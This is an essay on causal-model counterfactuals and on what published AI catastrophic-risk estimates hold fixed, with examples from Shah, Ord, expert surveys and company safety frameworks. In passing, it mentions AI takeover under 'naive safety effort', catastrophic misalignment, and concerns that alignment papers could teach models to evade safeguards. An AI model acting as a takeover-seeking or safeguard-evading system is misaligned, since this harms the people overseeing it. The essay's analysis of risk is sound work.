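# Interventionist counterfactuals and what AI risk models can coherently hold fixed

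## Interventions, response functions and the frozen-effort estimate

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) give the probability of outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. That probability depends on how capable AI becomes and how much people do to make it safe. Many forecasters handle the second factor by supposing that safety effort (the resources and attention that people spend on making AI less dangerous) stays at its current level while capabilities advance. An estimate made this way is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen under a condition that may not hold. One branch of causal theory treats such conditions as interventions, which are changes made to one part of a system from outside while the other parts keep working as before.

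Safety effort has risen as AI has grown more capable, and it changes in response to accidents, public alarm and risk estimates themselves. A forecaster who writes "a 20% chance of catastrophe if safety effort stays as it is" could therefore mean that budgets and headcounts stay at this year's figures while AI systems become far stronger. The forecaster could also mean that developers keep their current rules, which may already require more precautions at higher capability, or that people go on reacting to danger as readily as they do now, in which case effort rises a good deal. In the small model below, the probabilities under these three readings differ by more than a factor of two.

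### A small causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that describe how each variable depends on its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) builds one for a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and on the knob's position, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, these have a direction. Turning down the flame leaves the meat rarer, but taking the meat off doesn't affect the flame. Variables whose values come from outside the equations, like the knob's position, are exogenous, and those the equations determine are endogenous.

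A model of AI risk can be almost as small. Let $C_t$ stand for the capability of the strongest AI systems in year $t$, $E_t$ for safety effort in that year, $S_t$ for safety knowledge and $h_t$ for the danger of catastrophe. Capability depends on last year's capability and on background conditions such as the supply of chips. The other equations are

$$E_t = g(C_t, I_{t-1}, B_t, U_t), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + E_t, \qquad h_t = 0.04 \times \frac{C_t}{S_t}$$

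The response function $g$ describes how effort actually depends on capability, last year's incidents $I_{t-1}$, beliefs $B_t$ about the danger (including beliefs that people take from published estimates) and everything else that moves budgets, $U_t$. Effort and incidents affect each other, but the year subscripts separate these effects in time. Last year's incidents affect this year's effort, which affects later incidents, so no variable causes itself.

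Effort is a flow, an amount per year, and a modeller has to choose its unit: money, staff, compute or share of compute. The choice is not innocent. A developer that keeps safety work at 5% of a computing budget that doubles every year is also doubling its safety compute every year. Knowledge is a stock, the methods and understanding that past effort has built up. Freezing the flow therefore does not freeze the stock. At constant effort, knowledge keeps growing by the same amount each year, which may be much too slow if capability grows exponentially. (A more careful equation would let old knowledge lose value, since a method that works on one generation of systems may fail on the next.)

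The danger $h_t$ is a hazard rate: the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To get from hazard rates to a probability over several years, cut the period into short slices of length $dt$. The chance of getting through one slice is $1 - h\,dt$, and the chance of getting through them all is the product of these terms, which tends to $\exp(-H)$ as the slices shrink, where $H$ is the cumulative hazard, the yearly rates added up. Hence

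$$P = 1 - \exp(-H)$$

A hazard rate of 2% a year for five years gives $H = 0.10$ and $P = 9.5\%$. $P$ is slightly below 10% because a catastrophe in year five requires that none came earlier. If $H$ is uncertain, for example because a frightening incident might happen and make people more careful, the modeller should compute $P$ for each possible history and average the results. Putting the average $H$ into the formula overstates the risk.

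### What an intervention changes

The standard method for modelling interventions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, treats "had X been x" as an instruction to change the model minimally, by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and solving the equations again. In the grill example, someone pours in kerosene and lights it, so that the flame is low whatever the gas and the igniter are doing. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same because the change travels only from cause to effect. Freezing safety effort at one unit a year in Pearl's sense means replacing $E_t = g(\ldots)$ with $E_t = 1$.

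Setting effort at a low value is different from observing that effort is low. Low-effort years have mostly been years of weak AI, so someone who knows only that effort was low in a given year should guess that capability, and perhaps the danger, was low too. Setting effort low by intervention does not support that inference. Similarly, in a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a low barometer reading is a sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

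The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention by the kind of event that could carry it out. An intervention on effort, with respect to catastrophe, is a cause of effort that meets four conditions. It overrides all the usual causes of effort. It affects catastrophe only through effort. It is not itself caused by anything that affects catastrophe by another route. And it leaves the other causes of catastrophe unchanged, except those on the path through effort. A recession that cut safety budgets would not qualify, because it would also cut purchases of chips and slow capability. A government's decision to block safety spending because tests had shown current systems to be harmless would not qualify either, because that harmlessness also lowers the risk directly.

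Pearl's version does not require that any such event could occur. The encyclopedia entry on manipulability calls this a setting intervention. It contrasts this with a possibility-constrained intervention, which may be physically impossible but requires at least a coherent description of the change and some grounded theory of what would follow from it. Frozen effort trivially meets the weaker standard, because anyone can set $E = 1$ in a spreadsheet. Whether it meets the stronger one depends on facts about AI developers and governments.

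Replacing a single equation also presupposes modularity, the property that one equation of a causal model can change while the others keep holding. For frozen effort, this means that whatever keeps effort down does not change how capability grows, how effort turns into knowledge, or how the hazard depends on capability and knowledge. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many causal systems lack this property. In a toaster, moving the lever moves the rack, but the rack is bolted to the lever, so no separate cause can move the rack on its own while the toaster stays intact. Cartwright mainly disputes the claim that every effect has its own cause that can push it to any value. A frozen-effort estimate instead requires that a system with one law changed and the rest intact be possible, and about this Cartwright says only that there is no ground for assuming it must be. Hausman and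 Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument for a related principle, the causal Markov condition (roughly, that for anyone who knows a variable's direct causes, only its effects carry further information about it). They rejected some of the criticisms and rebuilt the argument. A modeller of AI risk doesn't need to settle the general dispute, because the estimate requires only that the effort equation can change independently of the others, which could be true even if many other causal systems are not modular.

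Pearl's procedure for taking evidence about the actual world into account has three steps: infer the background conditions from the evidence (which Pearl calls abduction), change the equation, and recompute. Suppose the response function is $E = C + U$, where $E$ is effort, $C$ is capability and $U$ is the background level of alarm, and that in some year capability was 2 and effort was 3. The first step gives $U = 1$, meaning that people were more alarmed than capability alone would explain. If the modeller then sets capability to 4 and leaves the effort equation alone, effort rises to 5, because the extra alarm carries over. Effort stays at 3 if the modeller also freezes it at its observed level.

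### Swapping one equation for another

The new equation can be a rule that depends on other variables as well as a constant. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, distinguish hard interventions, which set a variable's value, from soft interventions, which replace its mechanism and may change which variables it depends on. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, write a conditional intervention as $do\{A = h(X)\}$, where the rule $h$ sets A according to the circumstances X. They require that X contain nothing that A affects. A rule for this year's effort can therefore respond to last year's incidents but not to the consequences of this year's effort.

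Definitions of soft interventions differ in what they let the new equation depend on. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) allows only causes that already appeared in the old equation. That would exclude a rule tying safety spending to an audit result that had never influenced it before, so the looser definition, which allows new causes, is more useful for AI policy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) goes further and allows replacements that take the old mechanism as an input. One example is "half of what people would otherwise have spent", $E = \tfrac{1}{2}g(\ldots)$, and computing it requires a view about $g$.

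Macroeconomists routinely work with such models. *What is macroeconomic causality?* discusses one with equations for demand, inflation and the rule by which the central bank moves the real interest rate when expected inflation or output changes. An economist can fix the interest rate at a number, change the coefficients in the rule so that the bank reacts more sharply to inflation, or leave the rule alone and see how the interest rate moves after a shock to demand. "Unchanged monetary policy" could therefore mean a constant interest rate or a constant rule, just as "unchanged safety effort" could mean a constant level of effort or a constant rule for setting it.

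### Three candidates for what stays fixed

An effort path is a list of effort levels by date, fixed in advance whatever happens. In the frozen-effort counterfactual, effort stays at a stated level while capabilities advance, so the path is flat. A path can also rise, for instance by 10% a year, as long as no incident or leap in capability can alter it.

A policy rule specifies what effort or restriction applies in which circumstances. An actor can adopt the rule, or a modeller can impose it. For example, a rule might set effort at one unit a year until capability reaches 4, and at four units a year from then on. Effort can change under a policy rule, but only as the rule specifies.

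The response function, introduced earlier as $g$, describes actual behaviour, which may differ from a policy rule. For example, a developer's written rule may call for a pause at some level of capability, but the developer may reach that level and postpone the pause for a quarter because a competitor is about to release a product. The response function includes that postponement, along with any lobbying, panic or unexpected conscientiousness.

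An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose capability doubles every year, from 1 in the first year to 16 in the fifth, and knowledge starts at 1. Suppose also that the true response function is $E = C$.

| Year | Capability | Hazard rate, effort frozen at 1 | Hazard rate, policy rule | Hazard rate, response function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
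| 2 | 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.4% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 16 | 10.7% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Probability of catastrophe over five years | | 22.7% | 13.2% | 9.5% |

All three columns use the same capability path and the same equations for knowledge and hazard, so the entire spread from 9.5% to 22.7% comes from the equation for effort. The order of the estimates is specific to this example, since a rule stricter than people's actual behaviour would bring the policy-rule estimate below the response-function estimate.

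The last column also shows how estimating the hazard equation from history can go wrong. If effort keeps pace with capability, the hazard rate stays at 2% while capability grows sixteenfold. A statistician with only that record might well conclude that capability does not matter and write $h_t = 0.02$. This equation fits the record perfectly, but it still gives 9.5% when effort is frozen, whereas the model that generated the record gives 22.7%. The encyclopedia entry on manipulability uses a pair of linear models to make the general point that substituting one equation into another can preserve every observed correlation and still change what the model implies about interventions.

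### Letting effort follow capability

When the response function stays fixed, the modeller intervenes only on capability, setting $C$ to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and letting $E = g(\ldots)$ determine effort. In the notation of causal models, with $c$ for the capability path and $e$ for the frozen level of effort, the response-function estimate is $P(\text{catastrophe} \mid do(C = c))$ and the frozen-effort estimate is $P(\text{catastrophe} \mid do(C = c, E = e))$. The second estimate includes an extra intervention, on effort, which a forecaster who says that effort "stays as it is" may not have noticed making.

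The modeller must also choose how the extra capability arrives. Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, proposes keeping every equation and changing only the values of exogenous variables. In Vandenburgh's firing-squad example, a court's order makes the captain signal, and the signal makes two soldiers shoot. If one soldier had fired, then on Pearl's reading he would have fired without a signal. On Vandenburgh's reading the court would have given the order, so the other soldier would have fired too (unless the model allows for soldiers who shoot unprompted). For AI, this means supposing cheaper chips or a lucky algorithmic discovery and using the unchanged capability equation to work out the gain. De Aguas and Jullum offer a controlled version, in which the modeller names the background conditions that may differ and holds all the others at their actual values.

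In the small model the two methods agree because effort has no influence on capability. They give different answers if effort does influence capability, for example because safety effort includes the power to pause training. Under $do(C = c)$, a pause has no effect on capability, because the intervention has removed the equation through which the pause would act. Under a change in chip supply, a pause still lowers capability below the level that the chips alone would suggest. The change in background conditions seems the more faithful reading of a question about a world in which people keep responding as they do now, at least where pausing is a realistic option.

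People also choose the response function, at least in part, and might choose differently. Hammond and colleagues represent each agent's decision rule as a variable with its own causes. This lets them separate pre-policy interventions, which agents see before they choose a rule, from post-policy interventions, which come afterwards. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that agents cannot adapt to post-policy interventions, even if the rule they chose no longer makes sense. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to mixed cases in which some agents see a change coming and others do not. If a jump in capability takes everyone by surprise, they respond according to the existing $g$. A rise that developers and governments have expected for years gives them time to change $g$, whether by preparing better or by getting used to the danger. Holding the response function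 fixed over five years of foreseeable progress therefore assumes that they do neither.

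## Reading what a published risk estimate holds fixed

Forecasters usually state their estimates in ordinary language rather than in the notation of causal models. They say that AI will probably be safe "by default", that a capability is unacceptable "absent" safeguards, or that a figure assumes "business as usual". The reader has to work out which equation, if any, the forecaster has replaced, and five questions are usually enough to do so.

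1. Whose effort does the estimate hold fixed? It could be everyone's, or only that of one company, research community or government. If one group stops, all the others can still react.
2. Which quantity stays fixed? Money, staff, compute and working practices can move separately, so a frozen budget is compatible with a complete change in what the budget pays for.
3. From what date? The date determines how much safety knowledge the scenario starts with.
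4. What may still respond? Even with research hours frozen, a regulator could tighten its rules or a developer could postpone a release.
5. Does the forecaster condition on low effort or impose it? Conditioning corresponds to observing that effort is low, and imposing to setting it low by intervention. If people usually react to alarming incidents, then most futures in which they never react are ones without alarming incidents, and those futures may be safer for reasons unrelated to effort.

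Some forecasters hold nothing fixed. Their figures are plain predictions, which already include whatever reaction they expect from other people. (A reader also has to check which outcome a figure covers, since some forecasters count only extinction, and others add misuse or a permanent loss of control.)

### Rohin Shah's 90%

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student working on AI safety at Berkeley. One interviewer asked how likely things were to go well "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%. The summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* gives the condition as "without any additional intervention from current longtermists", meaning people who give great weight to the far future when they decide what to work on. An online post of the interview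 shortened this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention, and left out whose intervention was meant. The figure is old, but forecasters still use all three kinds of wording.

The three versions describe different worlds. If nobody intervenes further, all safety work stops in August 2019 while capabilities advance, which is harsher than freezing effort at its 2019 level. If "us" means the people in the conversation and their colleagues, and they stop doing safety research, everyone else carries on and even the colleagues may still work on policy. The longtermist version removes everything longtermists do, including work other than research. Shah later called this version the best of the three.

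Near the end of the interview, Shah described the scenario he had in mind, in which the AI safety field vanishes but its past work remains. Conscientious AI researchers also remain, including those who came to safety problems without any influence from effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, which includes many longtermists). Shah expected these researchers to notice failures and correct them.

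That answers most of the five questions. The scenario removes all of longtermists' effort from August 2019 onward. AI researchers, companies and governments may still respond. Shah also imposes the change. The field disappears for no stated reason, so its disappearance is not evidence that the problem turned out to be easy.

Most of Shah's optimism depends on researchers and developers being able to respond to the risks. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and that researchers would fix the causes and not just the symptoms. As a precedent, he cited the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He also expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. If AI instead went from below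 human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at around 70%, maybe more. So his 90% can't support a claim that AI would be safe if nobody cared about safety.

In the small model's notation, Shah splits effort into a longtermist part and a remainder, $E = E_L + E_R$, and sets only $E_L$ to zero, while $E_R$ keeps its own response function. Suppose total effort would have followed capability, $E = C$, and longtermists supply a quarter of it. Without them, effort is $0.75C$, and the probability of catastrophe over five years rises from 9.5% to 11.8%. Freezing everyone's effort at one unit gives 22.7%. In this model, a reader who takes "no additional intervention by longtermists" to mean "no increase in anyone's effort" would therefore be off by almost a factor of two.

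In later online comments, Shah gave a second number, a risk of about 1 in 20 with action from longtermists, compared with 1 in 10 without it. He reached it by supposing that their work halves the risk, and he called it "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. He thought far more effort from longtermists might lower the risk to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30. He expected diminishing returns and doubted that extra work by longtermists would draw much extra work from everyone else. In the small model, a group would have to supply about 63% of all effort for its departure to double the risk, so Shah's guess of one half implies that longtermists do a large share of the useful work or that their work is unusually effective.

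He then raised both figures because he was pessimistic about worlds in which AI capability jumps suddenly. He thought this should perhaps add 5 percentage points to the risk without longtermists and 4 points to the risk with them, for totals of roughly 15% and 9%. On these numbers, longtermists remove half of the original risk but only a fifth of the added risk, as one would expect if a sudden jump leaves everybody less time to learn from failures.

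Shah now leads Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In a December 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave no new probability. He considered catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals disastrously at odds with people's, plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it, but he knew of no compelling argument that it happens by default. He also expected safety research largely to keep pace if AI starts to speed up AI research, because the same systems can accelerate both, provided that developers devote the compute to it. He was less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills and whose practitioners may not want to use AI in this way. In effect, Shah has separate response functions for technical work, which increases with AI capability,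 and governance, which lags behind.

An example from the same interview shows why it matters which quantity is held fixed. Two or three years earlier, people were fairly keen on adding AI alignment papers to training data so that models could help with alignment research. By late 2025, Shah said, opinion had moved towards filtering these papers out, because they might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or to evade safeguards. A developer that held its practices fixed would have kept adding the papers, whereas one that held its budget fixed could have switched to filtering them out at little cost.

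The 2019 question would also be hard to repeat today. Shah told Wiblin that safety teams inside companies are probably the biggest force behind what happens on the technical side. The 2019 wording leaves unclear whether those teams belong to the AI safety field that vanishes or to the conscientious researchers who remain. A forecaster updating the 90% would have to decide this first, and could reasonably answer "I don't know", which a single percentage cannot express.

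### Toby Ord's one in six

*The Precipice*, a March 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Ord counts both human extinction and other events that permanently destroy humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. Unaligned AI is the largest single contributor, at one in ten. These figures are now dated, but Ord was unusually explicit about what they include.

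Ord's estimates do not hold anyone's effort fixed. In the book he writes that they "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". He put it more bluntly in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), where he said that the business-as-usual figure is about one in three, rather than his estimate of one in six. Ord expected people to respond because the technologies would become impossible to ignore as they matured, and because near misses would frighten people. But he expected the response to be incomplete. Countries had strategic reasons to build nuclear weapons despite the danger, and if estimates of AI risk vary, the developers with the lowest estimates will be the most willing to go ahead.

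Only the one-in-three figure holds something fixed, and the five questions show that it does so loosely. It holds fixed the effort of humanity as a whole from 2020 on. Ord described this effort as carrying on "mostly ignoring these risks", which has no unit. He agreed with Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, that he meant extrapolating present behaviour, not stopping all effort. But he also said that business as usual is hard to define, because the trends could stay at the same level or continue on the same trajectory. Over a century, the difference between the two becomes very large. Spending that grows by 10% a year is 2.6 times its starting level after ten years and nearly 14,000 times after a hundred.

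It is also unclear whether Ord conditions on neglect or imposes it. He expects near misses to make people take the risks more seriously, so a century in which people keep ignoring the risks probably has few near misses. Conditioning on neglect would therefore select for worlds in which the technologies are less dangerous. Imposing neglect means that the near misses happen and people ignore them, which is both stranger and more dangerous. Ord treats the gap between one in three and one in six as risk that people will remove by their efforts. This only makes sense if he imposes the neglect, because otherwise the two estimates would describe different kinds of worlds, and that difference would add to the gap or offset it.

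It also does not follow that AI risk under business as usual is twice one in ten, because Ord doubled the total risk, which includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war and much else. If the sources of risk are independent, their cumulative hazards add up to a total hazard $H$, and the total risk is $P = 1 - \exp(-H)$. The total hazard is 0.18 at one in six and 0.41 at one in three, so business as usual adds about 0.22. The AI risk is then 10% if none of this increase comes from AI, 28% if all of it does, and 21% if the hazard from every source grows in proportion. Ord expected a response to both AI and engineered pandemics, which makes the extremes unlikely, but his published numbers do not narrow the range further.

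A comparison between Ord and Shah shows what can go wrong when a reader skips the questions. Both gave a 10% risk from AI, and they look as if they agree. But Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. It includes everyone's response. Shah's original 10% leaves longtermists out. Shah made the comparison himself: with longtermists included, and supposing that AGI arrives this century, his figure was slightly over 1 in 20 and Ord's was 1 in 5. The apparent agreement was a fourfold difference. (Shah thought that even this was not very much, given how uncertain both numbers are. Ord likewise wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.)

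According to Shah, Ord preferred not to condition on anything because it is usually unclear what one is conditioning on, although in conversation he liked the formulation "without action from longtermists". Ord gave much the same reason in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, but admitted that unconditional estimates are difficult too, because they have to take into account whether people will follow the forecaster's advice. Unconditional estimates also hide the source of disagreements. Two forecasters who agree about the technology but disagree about how people will react to it will publish different numbers, and readers can't tell from the numbers where they disagree. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggested giving separate risk figures for society's current course, a wiser course and one with major mistakes. These figures would separate beliefs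 about AI from beliefs about how people will react to it.

### Surveys, company thresholds and models of misuse

The clearest wording comes from an August 2020 survey. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that the organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. According to one of the organisers, the median estimate of existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Respondents then estimated the risk if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or the related rationality movement put no further work or money into AI safety and governance. The median rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. Respondents were also told to assume no other important changes, for instance in beliefs about how important or tractable the problem is. This instruction makes the question one about an intervention. Without it, a respondent could reasonably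 infer that the community had stopped because the danger had turned out to be small.

In May 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, sent a survey to about 117 people, and 44 replied. It asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The question compares the actual world, with whatever safety research it actually does, to one where something like ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years before AGI arrives, with no other effects on the world. The answer is therefore the probability of a catastrophe that such an effort would have prevented, and it is little help in estimating what would happen if effort stayed low.

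Several people had trouble imagining such a large increase in technical research without related changes elsewhere. One respondent thought a world with that much technical work would probably also do far more work on governance and ethics. A commenter in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* argued that the ten thousand researchers would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical, and would drift into moral philosophy and political science, under another name if necessary.

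The two surveys are not directly comparable because their samples differed. Of the respondents who named an employer, about 2% in 2020 and 19% in 2021 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave much higher estimates than most. The rise from 10% to 25% within the 2020 survey is better evidence of how the condition affects estimates, since the same group answered both questions.

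In February 2026, attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in the field, answered the simpler question of how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. The median of 59 published answers was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question specified nothing to hold fixed, so each answer includes the attendee's own unstated guess about how people will respond to the risk. Attendees were also asked whether the field should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin". One commenter pointed out that some may have imagined dividing a fixed total, while others may have imagined more money for everything.

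A forecaster can also fix the kind of safety effort and leave the amount open. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. One of Cotra's premises was "naive safety effort", meaning that developers work hard to make their systems behave well in everyday use but are not especially vigilant about takeover. Developers could spend much more on this work and the premise would still hold. The argument describes what might follow if developers kept to that kind of work, but leaves open how likely they are to do so.

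Company safety frameworks use a counterfactual to decide when precautions should begin. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, explains that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name capability levels that they presume to pose unacceptable risks "absent protective measures". Pistillo also describes them as levels at which continuing without additional measures could be too dangerous. Read literally, the first description removes all safeguards and the second keeps the present ones, so a model could cross the threshold under one description but not the other. Both descriptions concern how one developer protects its own model, and the developer promises to add safeguards or stop before the supposed situation arises.

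SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the harm that attackers would do with little or no use of AI, then how much AI adds. This baseline differs from a frozen-effort estimate because it removes AI and leaves safety measures in place. It works for cyberattacks, which have a long history without AI, but the paper notes that scenarios in which people lose control of AI have no such baseline.

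| Source | Whose effort | What is fixed or changed | From when | What may still respond | Conditioned or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, second question (2020, history) | Longtermists and allied groups | All further work and funding, set to zero | August 2020 | Everyone else | Imposed |
| May 2021 survey (history) | Humanity | Technical safety research, raised enormously | Before AGI | Everything in the actual world; nothing else in the imagined one | Imposed |
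| Cotra (2022, history) | AI developers | The kind of safety work | Throughout the scenario | The amount of work | Imposed, as a premise |
| Company frameworks, as Pistillo describes them | One developer | Safeguards on its own model, absent or unchanged | When the model reaches the threshold | Not specified | Imposed |
| Murray and colleagues (2025) | Nobody, in the baseline | Attackers' use of AI, set to zero | Present conditions | Attackers, once AI is added | Imposed, on AI use |
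| February 2026 survey | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Everything | Neither |

The later steps of SaferAI's method do hold defences nearly fixed. When Murray and colleagues ask experts how AI changes the risk, they ask them to consider whether it will bring in more attackers and allow more attempts. The experts also consider which existing defences AI helps to overcome and which remain effective. The method therefore lets attackers adapt while defences stay mostly the same, which may be a fair approximation over the twelve months it covers.

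One advantage of the method is that events can prove a quantitative model wrong, but this test is harder to interpret when defenders respond to the threat. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly records showed no rise, they would count this as significant evidence against the model. But defenders who see the attacks coming may spend more on protection during the year, so the damage could stay flat even if the model was right about what AI would do against last year's defences. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs records of both the damage and what defenders did.

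## Writing "frozen safety effort" as a causal quantity

After identifying what an estimate holds fixed, the next step is to write it as a formula, because different formulas require different evidence. "The risk if safety effort stays frozen" could be written as any of three formulas. The first gives the risk in futures where effort happens to stay low. The second gives the risk if something holds effort at a chosen level while capabilities rise. The third gives the risk if capabilities rise and effort stays wherever it would have been without the rise.

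In the formulas below, $Y$ stands for a catastrophe within the period of the estimate, $E$ for safety effort, $c_0$ for today's AI capability and $c_1$ for advanced AI's. $Y(c, e)$ is the outcome when an intervention sets capability to $c$ and effort to $e$, and $P[Y(c, e)]$ is the probability that this outcome is a catastrophe. $E(c)$ is the effort people would make of their own accord at capability $c$.

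### Effort that happens to stay low

A forecaster who conditions on low effort reports $P(Y \mid E = \text{low})$, the share of low-effort futures that end in catastrophe. Low-effort futures tend to be ones where AI looks harmless, so this share can be a badly misleading estimate of what low effort would cause.

Suppose alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is hard or easy with probability 0.5 each. Safety effort stays low with probability 0.8 if alignment is easy, but 0.2 if it is hard, because worrying failures then prompt people to act. The following risks are all invented.

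| Effort | Risk if alignment is hard | Risk if alignment is easy | Risk when conditioning on this effort | Risk when imposing this effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 5% | 16% | 32.5% |
| High | 30% | 2% | 24.4% | 16% |

Low effort has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Hard alignment accounts for 0.1 of that, so only a fifth of the low-effort futures are hard ones, and the conditional risk is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. Four fifths of the high-effort futures are hard ones, which gives 24.4%. Going by these figures, a government could cut the risk by a third by discouraging safety work. But discouraging safety work does not make alignment any easier. If an intervention sets effort, the chance of hard alignment stays at 0.5, and the risk is 32.5% with low effort and 16% with high effort. The ranking reverses. (The two 16% figures match by coincidence.)

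With $d$ for the difficulty of alignment, the two calculations are

$$P(Y \mid E = e) = \sum_d P(Y \mid e, d)\,P(d \mid e), \qquad P(Y \mid do(E = e)) = \sum_d P(Y \mid e, d)\,P(d)$$

The two formulas use the same four risks and differ only in the weights. If effort stayed low with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, both conditional risks would be about 21.5%, and effort would seem to make no difference. The second formula assumes that difficulty is the only common cause of effort and catastrophe. Other common causes can produce the opposite error. For example, an intense race between countries might reduce safety effort and also make catastrophe more likely in other ways, so conditioning on low effort would overstate the harm from low effort.

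In *The Precipice Revisited*, his February 2024 talk, Ord draws the same distinction for climate change. Carbon emissions are now heading for a lower path than the worst one scientists had considered, partly because people acted. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles) from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This makes extreme warming less likely too, but nobody made the climate less sensitive. Ord calls this second kind of change in risk evidential rather than causal.

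In the alignment example, the news that effort will stay low changes the forecast both causally and evidentially. The forecast before the news is 20.2%. The causal part adds 12.3 points, because there is less effort in both kinds of world. The evidential part subtracts 16.5 points, because the news makes it likely that alignment is easy. A forecaster who reports only the resulting 16% has mixed the two. People can easily do this without noticing because they readily reason from effects back to causes, as Vandenburgh points out with the sentence "If the grass were wet, then it must have rained".

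Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. Traders in these markets bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition fails. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices of such bets give $P(A \mid B)$, whereas a decision maker needs $P(A \mid do(B))$. One of Dynomight's examples is a market on whether there will be a nuclear war if the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone, but also what the order reveals about the president's mood and what he might do next. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to make decisions, rejected Dynomight's conclusion and replied that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of conditional. But Hanson had acknowledged in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision makers know things that traders don't. Safety effort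 seems to be a clear case of this, since developers see test results that the public does not.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a partial remedy, using a legislative pause on frontier AI training as its example. The company restricts its AI forecaster to questions with a single decision-maker, full context, and a decision that comes soon and is hard to undo. Worldwide safety effort depends on many decision-makers who revise their budgets every year, so the remedy would work at best for a single law or a single developer's commitment. For a broader estimate, forecasters can estimate the risk separately for the case where alignment is hard and the case where it is easy, then weight the two estimates by how likely they think each case is today.

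### Effort at a chosen level

When an intervention sets effort, the relevant quantity is the controlled direct effect, which compares two levels of capability at the same level of effort:

$$\mathrm{CDE}(e) = P[Y(c_1, e)] - P[Y(c_0, e)]$$

Published frozen-effort estimates usually correspond to the first term alone. Subtracting the second term removes the risk that would exist even if capabilities stayed constant.

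Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace this quantity to a 1986 paper by Robins. They explain that every definition of a direct effect concerns whether the outcome would have been different if the cause had been different but some intermediate variable had "remained unchanged". The definitions differ in what "unchanged" means. In the controlled direct effect, it means that someone has intervened to fix the variable at a particular value.

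The controlled direct effect of capability growth therefore depends on the level at which effort is frozen. In the small model, with effort frozen at one unit, the five-year risk is 5.6% if capability doesn't grow and 22.7% if it doubles every year, a direct effect of about 17 points. With effort frozen at four units, the same growth raises the risk from 2.0% to 7.5%, a direct effect of about 5.5 points. A forecaster who says "with frozen effort" without giving the level leaves out a number that can change the answer threefold.

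Pearl calls this approach prescriptive in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). In his example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find the controlled effect of the drug, a researcher gives every patient the same dose of aspirin and compares those who get the drug with those who don't. The researcher needs to randomise both the drug and the aspirin, but doesn't need to know how much aspirin patients would take if left alone. Similarly, a forecaster who fixes effort at a stated level doesn't have to predict how people will respond to AI, which is probably why frozen-effort estimates are popular. The forecaster does need a well-defined way to intervene on effort. Richardson and Rotnitzky stress this requirement for intermediate variables generally.

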